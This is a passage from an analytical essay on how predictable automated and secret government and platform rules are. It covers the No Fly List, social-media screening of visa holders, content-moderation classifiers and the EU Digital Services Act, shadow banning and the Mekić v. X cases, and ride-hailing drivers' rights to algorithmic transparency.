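The plaintiffs pointed out that the Supreme Court's earlier cases involved people already suspected or convicted of a crime, which the No Fly List doesn't require. A judge could detain a juvenile as dangerous only with probable cause to believe he had committed a crime, and the death penalty defendants had been convicted of murder. Fisher thought this difference mattered more to the plaintiffs' other due process claims than to vagueness, but it matters a great deal for predictability. Most people can avoid those predictions of dangerousness by not committing a crime, but someone who obeys every law can still be put on the No Fly List.

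Secrecy also has a different effect here than it had with SyRI. Dutch officials had to investigate Els before they could penalise her, so the detection rule stayed separate from the conduct rule. With the No Fly List, US officials penalise people on suspicion alone, so the detection rule is in practice a conduct rule.

The government has good reasons not to publish a list of warning signs. Someone planning an attack could read it and avoid showing those signs, and explaining how officials learned about a particular trip might expose an informant. A fixed list would also miss new methods of attack.

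But the government could give some advance notice without revealing its warning signs, by naming things that will never put someone on the list. Agencies already may not nominate a person solely because of race, religion or activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech. The word "solely" limits how much this rule helps. A man who has downloaded a radical preacher's lectures knows that the downloads alone should not put him on the list, but he doesn't know whether they will count against him if he also visits Yemen.

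### Screening visa holders' social media

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one aimed partly at foreigners who "espouse hateful ideology" and the other at antisemitism. On March 6 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to cancel the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. Press reports said the initiative would use AI. The EFF, a digital rights group, alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search visa holders' accounts for opinions it dislikes. The group represents three labour unions in a lawsuit over this monitoring.

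The best-documented cases began with people looking up names on a website. They came to light in a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association that went to trial in July 2025. The AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) summarises the evidence. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it regards as anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. Analysts wrote reports on about 200 protesters, some of which repeated unchecked allegations. A senior DHS official approved every referral he received and sent it to the State Department, where senior official John Armstrong could revoke visas himself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio decided the cases of green-card holders (permanent residents).

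This is one side's account, but much of it follows the trial judge's findings, which the plaintiffs say the government has not contested on appeal. In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the government denies that any surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three green-card holders named in the unions' lawsuit. Neither document shows an AI system selecting anyone who then lost a visa.

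There is some firm evidence of broader screening. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles green card and other applications, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. In April 2025 the software company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. The unions allege that agencies also use commercial monitoring tools, some with AI features. In its motion, the government neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that agencies use different technologies for different purposes. It remains unknown how any such tool classifies a post or how often it is wrong.

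### The written standard and the one officials applied

The written standard for revoking a visa was fairly strict. In a cable of March 25, 2025, the State Department told consular officers that social media posts might justify further questions. Officers could revoke a visa only if they had specific information, not just a suspicion, that its holder was ineligible under a particular legal provision.

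The trial judge, William Young, found that Armstrong had no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, and that he decided for himself. In the AAUP's account of Armstrong's testimony, calling Israel an "apartheid state" or calling for divestment could be a ground for deportation. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an opinion piece criticising her university's president. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa while acknowledging that DHS had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the recommendation. The difference between the cable and this decision is an example of the failure Fuller described, in which officials announce one rule and enforce another.

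In March 2025 Rubio promised "zero tolerance for foreign visitors who support terrorists". In April USCIS said that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. In June the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and it later extended the screening to other visas. A foreign doctoral student who followed these announcements would know that officials may read her posts and roughly which subjects are risky, but not whether they would treat a call for a ceasefire as support for Hamas.

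A visa applicant can't be sure that posting nothing publicly is safe. According to the government's summary of the unions' complaint, a cable of May 30, 2025 directed officers to consider whether having a private account or no online presence affected the credibility of applicants associated with Harvard.

Another, much clearer State Department policy directed officers to search applicants' work histories for jobs such as content moderation, fact-checking and misinformation research. A fact-checker could easily tell that the policy applied to her, but she couldn't change her work history. Biz Legal Services' *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (2026) reports that a federal judge stayed the policy on July 14, 2026 because it amounted to unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination.

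### The court cases in late 2026

The clearest ruling on vagueness concerned Mahmoud Khalil, a green-card holder and recent Columbia University graduate who had been prominent in campus protests. The government relied partly on a statute that allows deportation if the Secretary of State decides that a person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest. In May 2025, Judge Michael Farbiarz found that the statute was probably too vague as applied to Khalil. The earlier publicly known cases, including those of a Haitian paramilitary leader and a senior Hamas official, involved conduct abroad. Khalil had acted only in the United States, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had not determined that Khalil's conduct affected relations with any other country. Reason quotes Farbiarz as writing that someone who wants to avoid deportation under this statute will "have to go quiet"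 or work out the foreign policy questions himself.

In 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court held that Judge Farbiarz had no jurisdiction because such challenges must first go through the immigration courts. Khalil's lawyers have since raised the vagueness argument in another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit.

According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), Young dismissed the vagueness claim in the professors' case early on because he held that the constitutional requirement of clarity doesn't apply to unwritten policies. This leaves a large gap in the doctrine, because an agency that risks having a court strike down an unclear written rule may avoid a vagueness challenge altogether by leaving the rule unwritten.

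The professors won on other grounds. In September 2025 Young ruled that the government had a policy of targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech and that the policy violated the First Amendment. He set the policy aside in January 2026, and the government has appealed. The professors want the appeals court to add an injunction, because the government denies the policy ever existed and so does not accept that the ruling limits its actions.

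The unions' case is at an earlier stage. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss it on October 1, 2026, but the unions had won no relief by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. None of these rulings requires the government to tell visa holders which posts count against them.

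### Lawful things people gave up

Suppose Farah has written 40 posts about the war in Gaza, and an official would object to two of them. If she knew which two, she could delete them and keep the rest. She doesn't know, and losing her visa would end her degree, so she deletes all 40 and stops going to demonstrations. The less precisely people can predict what officials will object to, the more lawful behaviour they have to give up to be safe.

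The three unions surveyed their members about this. The government's motion sets out the results:

| Union | Members who knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media use | Non-citizens who responded | Changed their social media use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |
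| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Subtracting the non-citizens from the UAW figures leaves 513 people, presumably almost all citizens, and about half of them had also changed what they did online. The government can't deport citizens, but some of the teachers' union members said they were protecting relatives, colleagues or classmates. Members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration or of Israel. Some also reduced their union activity, and the EFF says one person decided not to report a wage theft claim.

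These percentages do not describe the unions' whole membership. The UAW alone has about 120,000 members in higher education, and the most worried members may have been the most likely to answer. The unions also collected the answers for a lawsuit.

Young's findings cover fewer people but are stronger evidence, because the witnesses testified at trial and he found them credible. Nadje Al-Ali, a Brown University professor with a green card, cancelled trips abroad, turned down a public leadership role, dropped research on Palestine and stopped signing open letters. Two other professors cut back their public writing and stayed away from protests. The Middle East Studies Association estimated that its membership would end the year about 10% below expectations. The government replies that these fears are unreasonable, since it has not targeted any of these members. However, even a small chance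 of arrest and deportation can be enough to make a cautious person give up such activities.

Not all of this shows the effect of an unclear rule. Al-Ali had good reason to think that officials were looking for pro-Palestinian advocacy, and a precise ban on it might have silenced her just as well. The unreported wage claim is a better example of over-compliance, because nothing the government announced suggested that anyone would lose a visa over such a claim. Neither the surveys nor the trial compared people under a vague rule with people under a clear one, so they can't show how much of the silence came from vagueness.

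The government's case for keeping its discretion is strongest in foreign policy. When Congress was considering the statute later used against Khalil, Abraham Sofaer testified for the Reagan administration that new crises arise daily and that a more precise definition would be "difficult and inadvisable". A Secretary of State may need to remove a foreign militia leader for reasons that nobody could have listed in advance. But that need doesn't explain why officials couldn't say whether an opinion piece about divestment counts as support for terrorism. Farah would learn from the answer what she could safely write, but not how to hide a plot. Young found that the policy's purpose was to frighten people like her into silence, and an unclear rule does that better than a clear one.

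## Content moderation: published rules, automated removal and hidden demotion

Farah could find no policy that told her which posts would lose her the visa. Social media platforms, by contrast, publish long rules on threats, nudity, fraud and much else, and anyone can read them before posting. But platforms disclose much less about the software that applies those rules, and they don't always tell users what it has done to their posts.

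Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and acting on them. The platform may remove a post, show it to fewer people (demotion), stop paying its author or suspend the account.

### One post, from policy to strike

Greta, a hypothetical user, writes about her amateur football team. Her platform bans threats of violence but allows obvious jokes. After a bad match she posts, "If we lose like that again, I'll kill our goalkeeper." The whole team laughs, including the goalkeeper.

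Long before this, the platform paid reviewers to label several hundred thousand old posts as threats or not threats, following internal instructions more detailed than the public policy. Engineers then trained a classifier on the labels. It gives every new post a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the post looks more like those the reviewers labeled as threats. Finally, staff chose two thresholds. The platform demotes posts that score 0.60 or more and removes those that score 0.80 or more.

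| What Greta might have written | Score | What the platform does | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll have a word with our goalkeeper" | 0.04 | Shows the post normally | Nothing |
| "I'll strangle our goalkeeper" | 0.71 | Keeps the post out of search results and recommendations | Nothing |
| "I'll kill our goalkeeper" | 0.83 | Removes the post and records a strike | That she broke the policy on violence |

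A strike is a mark on an account, and penalties get heavier as strikes accumulate. YouTube normally starts with a warning and closes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Strikes are the most predictable part of the process, because platforms tend to publish how many a user can have and when they expire. Greta can therefore know that she has two strikes left without knowing which of her jokes would earn her another.

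### The published rule and the enforced rule

Greta reads a policy that allows jokes, but the system removes any post that scores 0.80 or more. The part of this rule that matters most to her is how words become a score, and nobody wrote that part. The classifier learned it from reviewers' labels, including their mistakes. Its only input is the text of her post, which doesn't show that she and the goalkeeper are friends.

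The threshold widens the gap between the published rules and what the platform removes. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that careful reviewers would call 83 of every 100 posts scoring about 0.83 threats. If the platform removes all 100, it removes 17 posts that break no rule, and it knows this when it sets the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would keep those 17 posts online, but also the 83 threats. A platform with far more posts than any staff could read has to accept some wrongful removals and some missed threats, but neither appears in the policy Greta reads.

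A platform can also change its removal threshold without changing its written policy. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company's systems would need much more confidence before removing a post. He estimated that one or two of every ten recent removals might have been mistakes. Meta also loosened some written rules at the same time and published the new versions, but it did not publish the new thresholds.

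Fuller demands that officials enforce the rule they announced. Greta's platform can't follow its policy exactly at this scale, because the only tool fast enough for the job applies an approximation of it. This is an unusual way to fail Fuller's demand. The State Department official who revoked a student's visa over an opinion piece, for example, could have followed the written standard.

### What European law makes platforms tell their users

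The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Article 14 requires a platform's terms to explain in clear language what restrictions it may impose and what tools, including algorithms, it uses to moderate content. The platform must also tell users about significant changes to the terms. The act's definition of content moderation, in the text published by the Council of the EU, includes demotion, so the terms must cover that too, though they don't have to give thresholds.

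Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for each restriction. The platform must tell the user what it did and, where relevant, for how long; which facts it relied on; whether it used automation; which law or clause the post broke and why; and how to contest the decision. This is more than an American lender owes Carla, since the lender can name a factor without explaining how it counted against her. But the explanation still comes after the fact. The duty applies at the latest from the date of the restriction, according to Prighter's online copy of the chapter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

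Under the act, platforms must give reasons for their moderation decisions, even when software made the decision alone. They do not have to give reasons to people who spread deceptive high-volume commercial content, which roughly means spam sent through bots, fake accounts or similar manipulation.

Under Article 20, users can complain to the platform for at least six months after a decision, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The act also covers strikes for manifestly illegal content. A platform must suspend people who frequently post such content, but only after warning them, and it must describe this policy in detail in its terms. Greta's joke was legal, so these rules on strikes don't cover her.

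### How specific the reasons are

All but the smallest online platforms must also send each statement of reasons, with personal data removed, to a public European Commission database. This gives researchers billions of decisions to study. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024), an early analysis, estimated that more than 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms rather than on any law.

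That is unsurprising, since a platform's terms usually ban most of what the law bans, and citing them is easier than working out the law of 27 countries. But the statement often doesn't identify the particular term, which is what matters to a user. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that platforms seldom filled in the optional fields for detail, that their free-text explanations were often formulaic, and that nearly half of the platforms in one study gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

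The form's design is part of the problem. A platform must choose one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. One catch-all, for other violations of the platform's terms, has subcategories for nudity and for goods the platform doesn't allow, which largely overlap with other categories. As Ranucci and colleagues point out, a post that breaks a specific rule always breaks the terms as well, so both categories are accurate and the platform has no guidance on which to choose. They also had a language model sort 447 policy documents into the categories. It often disagreed with their human annotator, and they rightly relied more on their analysis of the form itself.

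The data on automation are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the database with the platforms' transparency reports. The two should agree, but Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn reported far more automated moderation in their transparency reports than in their statements of reasons. If the statements that users receive contain the same error, some people don't know that software removed their posts.

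Outsiders can't check whether a platform's stated reason was correct, because the database doesn't include the post. The records also may not show whether a platform has changed its behaviour. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examined 1.58 billion actions by eight platforms around the 2024 European elections and found almost no change in moderation, apart from delayed action by LinkedIn against election misinformation. Either the platforms moderated as usual or the records were too coarse to show what changed.

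These studies examined the database, however, and the message a user receives may be fuller. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the database form has no field for how to contest a decision, although the statement sent to the user must include this. It examined 25 real entries from 25 platforms, but not the messages users received. There is less evidence that the messages are also vague. In a study cited by Ranucci and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis matched 100 of TikTok's statements to clauses in its terms and found that both were often broad. If both are vague, Greta can look up the rule she broke and still not know what to write next time.

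### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover or accept binding commitments instead (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Reddit and Roblox to its list of these platforms, and ChatGPT as a search engine.

The first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Much of the enforcement in 2026 has been about risk assessments, children's safety and addictive design, which are the themes of Sarah K's review for a campaign group, *What the first half of 2026 tells us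 about DSA enforcement* (2026).

The decision closest to Greta's problem came on November 30, 2026, when the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta binding. Meta has four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Reporting will take no more than two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In its preliminary findings a year earlier, the Commission had objected that users who appealed could not add explanations or evidence. An appeal that lets Greta write "he's my friend and it was a joke" could supply the fact the classifier lacked. None of these decisions depended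 on how specific a statement of reasons has to be, so platforms still have little guidance on what "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" means.

### Equally accurate classifiers disagree about individual posts

Greta couldn't be sure what would happen to a borderline joke even if the platform went much further than the law requires and published its policy, the reviewers' instructions, all the labelled posts and the training code. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) show why in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*.

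The researchers took the most accurate of eight popular, freely available classifiers for toxic text and trained its base model 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the examples. They kept the 35 models that did about as well as the original and repeated this with a second classifier.

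| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 40 | 20 |
| Models accurate enough to keep | 35 | 16 |
| Texts on which at least two models disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two models | 8.3% | 6.9% |

For 34.2% of the texts, the decision depended on which of the 35 models a platform happened to use. Adding models can raise this share but not lower it, because a text counts if even one model disagrees with the rest. The 8.3% figure is more useful to Greta because it estimates how often a newly trained model would reverse the old one's decision on texts like these.

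Together they also show how evenly the models were split. If a share *p* of the models would remove a text, two models picked at random disagree about it with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

Pairs of models disagreed about 24% of the time on the contested texts (8.3 divided by 34.2), which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.14 or 0.86, or an average split of roughly five models against thirty. The typical contested text therefore divided the models less evenly than Gomez and colleagues suggest when they compare them to judges who toss a coin. The decision still depended on which single model the platform happened to use.

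Real platforms probably see less disagreement than this. Researchers had designed several of the test sets to be difficult, and the original classifier was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four. On the fourth it was 83% accurate, but its retrained versions still gave conflicting verdicts on 28.6% of texts. The models disagreed more on texts that had divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed even when the annotators were unanimous. People also face more of this uncertainty when writing about some subjects than others. With the first classifier, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts got conflicting verdicts, compared with around 30% of texts hostile to women or men.

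An engineer who used the published materials to train a copy of the classifier for Greta would therefore get different results from the platform's for some posts, unless the platform had also published the seed. Greta can tell from the policy which posts clearly fall inside or outside the rule, but she can't use it to predict the outcome for posts close to the line. For those, she needs the exact model, which will help her only until the next retraining.

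Large language models could narrow part of this gap. A platform can give a model the written policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy, so that Greta and the software at least start from the same text. OpenAI released open-weight models for this purpose in October 2025. But models still have to interpret words like "threat", and may do so differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven moderation systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Using more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about different groups of people, it found that the systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate speech ratings. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Because the study compared different companies' products, it shows that the choice of supplier matters greatly, not that any one system's ratings are random.

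### Whether telling people works

Greta could get a reliable forecast for a single post if the platform scored it before publication and showed her the result. Twitter tested something similar. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked some users to reconsider when they were about to post something its software classified as offensive. These users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Some deleted or revised the tweet, and the group as a whole also wrote fewer offensive tweets later.

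A general reminder of the rules can also improve compliance. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), Matias displayed the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in a large Reddit science forum. Newcomers' compliance rose by more than eight percentage points, and the number of newcomers who took part rose by 70% on average. This is the cleanest test of advance notice among the moderation studies described here, although the forum had human moderators and unusually clear expectations.

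Explaining removals also seems to help. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and compared what happened after removals with and without an explanation. People who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. This matters for platforms that say they can't afford to explain removals, because a bot's message costs almost nothing. But the study was observational. Moderators may have given explanations more often to people who looked willing to learn, or in communities with simpler rules, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

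Explanations may also reach people who have done nothing wrong. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied 85.5 million posts in two Reddit communities and matched users who had seen an explanation of someone else's removal with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one went on to post more and interact more with others. Users cannot learn from other people's removals in this way when a platform sends its reasons privately or gives none.

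*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) used a better method to isolate cause and effect. Facebook's software scores comments and is more likely to act on those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, so any sudden difference in what the commenters do next is probably due to the enforcement. The study applied this reasoning to 412 million comments, allowing for the fact that a score above the threshold doesn't guarantee action.

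Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even among other participants. People whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than the drop in their commenting. Hiding a comment had small and statistically insignificant effects. These results fit the idea that people learn from a sanction only if they notice it, but don't prove it, because hiding is also a milder penalty.

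Most of these studies measure success in a way that doesn't show how much people improved their behavior and how much they gamed the system. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted rule-breaking by the comments Facebook later hid or deleted, and the 2019 Reddit study counted later removals. Fewer removals show that people adapted to enforcement, but someone who has stopped insulting people looks the same in such data as someone who has learned to word insults so that the software misses them.

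### Demotion without notice

Shadow banning means restricting a user's visibility without telling them. The user sees their own posts as usual, but others can't find them or rarely come across them.

Greta's "strangle" post got this treatment. It had 90 views, when her posts normally get between 100 and 400. She can't tell whether the platform demoted it or people were watching the cup final. Suppose the reach of her posts typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, and demotion halves it. By a standard statistical calculation, she would need about 16 posts with violent jokes and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, she couldn't rule out that her followers don't like the jokes.

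A user who doesn't know that her post was demoted can't learn from the decision. If she broke a rule, she may break it again. She also can't appeal if the classifier made a mistake, so the platform doesn't find out about the error either.

Platforms hide some penalties from spammers so that they won't know they have been penalized. Someone who sells fake watches from 500 accounts will replace any account that the platform openly closes, and will learn from each closure what to avoid. If the accounts seem to work but nobody sees their posts, he wastes his time and gets no feedback. Reddit long used shadow bans in this way, but also applied them to ordinary people who broke its rules. In 2015 it introduced open suspensions for those people as "a transparent alternative".

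Regulators are insisting on action against fake accounts. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission criticised Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) for failing to detect fake accounts that post large volumes of scam advertisements, often automatically.

The EU's Digital Services Act tries to let platforms secretly demote only spammers. It lists shadow banning among the restrictions that normally require a statement of reasons, with an exception only for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. On that wording, a network of fake accounts that spreads political propaganda and sells nothing would be entitled to reasons. The exception also depends on the platform's judgment of who is a spammer. If software mistakes a small business for one, the business gets no statement, so it doesn't know to object.

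A platform's recommendation system may also show a post to few people because it predicts that hardly anyone will be interested, which isn't a restriction in the legal sense. The DSA requires platforms to publish the main criteria behind their recommendations, but it doesn't require a statement of reasons for every post that ranks low. Greta can't tell whether her post was demoted or was just unpopular.

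### Mekić v. X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter), posted a link to a news article about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. The article reported criticism that the law would mean scanning the private chats of hundreds of millions of people. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the article also contained the term "child porn", and X's automated system flagged the post.

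X then restricted the whole account. Mekić's name no longer appeared as a suggestion when people tried to mention him, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. X didn't tell him, and he found out two days after the post because other users said they couldn't find him.

When he wrote to X, an automatic reply referred him to the help centre. X said it sent a second message in November describing its detection system in general terms. Its lawyers did not confirm until January 2024, after he had gone to court, that the post had triggered the restriction and that X had found no violation and lifted it.

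Mekić represented himself in a small claims procedure. X argued that he could still use the service's main functions and that its terms allowed it to restrict access. In July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected both arguments. It held that terms allowing X to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason were unfair to consumers, and that X had broken its contract with Mekić. It awarded him $1.87, the part of his subscription fee for the period of the restriction.

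The court found that, under the DSA, hiding an account from search and from non-followers restricts the visibility of its posts, so X owed Mekić a statement of reasons. None of X's messages met the requirements for such a statement. X argued that its platform carries an enormous number of posts, but the court answered that large platforms have greater obligations under the act. It also ordered X to give him a contact point through which he could communicate quickly and effectively.

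The victory was narrower than some accounts suggest. The court found in its reasoning that X had breached Article 17, but refused to declare X's conduct unlawful on that basis because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him and had claimed no harm from the breach. The $1.87 was for breach of contract, so the judgment doesn't settle what a platform would have to pay for failing to give reasons. According to Peers, the EU courts have yet to clarify whether individuals can enforce the act themselves.

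Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, adds that platforms must send reasons unprompted, and that the act contains no general exception for cases where explaining is expensive or might help wrongdoers. He has some sympathy with both worries but considers them mostly theoretical while so many platforms explain too little. He also points out that Mekić's kind of shadow ban is easier to prove, because anyone can search for a name and see that it is missing. A user whose posts rank lower in recommendations can't check this way and may need a regulator or researcher with access to the platform's data.

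In a separate case under the GDPR, Mekić asked for X's internal moderation notes on his account. X handed over heavily redacted versions, arguing that the rest would expose trade secrets and help people get around its systems. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and assessed these claims item by item, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). It ruled that a general risk of circumvention did not justify withholding information. X had failed to show, for instance, how one user could exploit the labels its software had put on his account. But the court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because bots could use those times to learn how fast X's defences react.

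*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, had similarly argued that the notes would show wrongdoers the results of X's moderation but not the logic behind it. This also limits the notes' value to Mekić, who can learn how X labelled him but not which link would be safe to post next. X faced a penalty of €4,000 a day if it didn't comply, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Mekić spent two and a half years in court to find out what happened to one post, and most users will not do that.

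### How users guess

People who can't learn the rule make up theories about it. They compare view counts, ask friends to search for their accounts, and share lists of words that supposedly get posts demoted. Some of these theories are right, but others are false, like the rumour that SCHUFA's score depended on the make of a person's car. False theories about demotion are harder to disprove than that rumour, because a post without the suspect word sometimes does well by chance.

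Users then change their wording. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", the altered spellings, code words and symbols that people substitute for terms they expect the software to penalise. The best-known example is "unalive", which replaces "kill" or "die". This has the form of gaming, because it changes the proxy but not the message. But someone who writes "unalive" in a post about preventing suicide may be protecting a permitted post from a classifier's mistake, much as Els might run the tap to avoid being mistaken for a cheat.

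Readers outside the group may not understand the code, and a person searching for help under the ordinary word may not find the post. If the platform never penalised the ordinary word, the author risked losing these readers without gaining any protection.

Rule-breakers use the same method, which gives some support to the platforms' fears. In a 2016 study of Instagram, Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their hashtags, a blunt and visible rule that let users see exactly which words to change. The communities moved to altered spellings that became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher around these variants, and the posts contained more material about self-harm. The study can't show that the block caused these differences, since the most committed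 members may have been the first to adopt the new spellings.

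## Platform workers: a legal duty to say how behaviour affects decisions

TikTok creators who guess wrongly about the software lose some of their audience. Drivers and couriers who work through apps make similar guesses about software that sets their pay and can end their job. A European Union directive comes very close to giving these workers a legal right to predictability, because it requires platforms to tell them how their behaviour affects automated decisions. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026.

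### What the apps decide and how drivers work it out

Uber's software does much of the work of a taxi firm's dispatcher and manager. It chooses which driver to offer a ride to, and the driver usually has less than ten seconds to accept. It sets the pay, either as a price shown in advance or as a rate per mile and minute, and adds bonuses, such as surge pay in busy areas and "quests" for completing a certain number of trips. It also tracks ratings and how many offers each driver accepts, and it can deactivate a driver's account, which amounts to dismissal.

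For *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues interviewed nine drivers in the north-eastern United States about these features. They also used a language model to search 65,377 posts and 1.4 million comments from two Reddit forums for drivers. It found 31,340 complaints about missing or misleading information, of which 37% concerned bonuses, 29% fares, 23% the allocation of rides and 11% routes. These counts are only a rough guide, because people who post on Reddit aren't typical drivers and the model made errors. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they identified only 55% of the concerns the model had flagged, though they expected later steps to filter out the errors.

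Drivers learn some of the rules by trial and error. One interviewee stopped chasing surges because she expected a $19 bonus to shrink to $8 by the time she arrived. Another thought 40 rides would earn her an extra $200, but found that the company only made up the difference if the rides brought in less than $200.

Drivers can learn how bonuses work by trial and error because they see the payment. This works much less well for learning how the app allocates rides, because they can't see the rides it offers to others. One forum member believed that logging off to work for a rival app puts a driver at the back of the queue. Others thought that accepting nearly everything brings better rides. The interviewees could not confirm such theories but acted on them. One set his app to accept every offer automatically and got some long trips for very little money. A woman took late-night trips to neighbourhoods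 that worried her because she feared that cancelling would damage her rating.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that, in research across a dozen countries, other drivers also accepted unsafe rides to protect their ratings and accounts. Like Farah, who deleted all 40 of her posts, they gave up something valuable to satisfy a rule that may not exist.

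Even a driver who knows a rule may have no time to use it. One interviewee in New Jersey showed the researchers that Uber paid $1.23 a mile and $0.21 a minute for pickups east of a certain highway, but $0.70 and $0.18 for pickups west of it. A ten-mile, twenty-minute trip would pay $16.50 if it started east of the highway and $10.60 if it started west. He had the rates but said he couldn't do the sums in the few seconds the app gave him.

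### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to International Employment Lawyer's *Uber and Ola lose digital rights claims*, the drivers had support from a drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. The drivers relied on the GDPR, as SCHUFA's critics did.

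They asked about rules as well as records. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, the requests to Ola included each driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" and information on how the company allocated journeys. The requests to Uber covered its upfront prices, how it calculated average ratings, and "batched matching", which pairs a group of waiting passengers with nearby drivers all at once. Uber had deactivated some of the drivers for alleged fraud.

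The companies replied that disclosure would weaken their security and expose trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. The court rejected this and found largely for the drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court held that a company can't use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. Drivers were entitled to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions in matching, fraud detection and pricing.

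For a driver who has already lost his account, this is an after-the-fact explanation. But an app matches a working driver with passengers many times a day, so he can use an explanation of past matches straight away, whereas Carla may apply for a loan only once in several years.

The drivers did not get their explanations promptly. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in the case of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, whom its software had dismissed. Eurofound puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. It is unclear whether this pressure eventually led Uber to give drivers a usable description of the rules.

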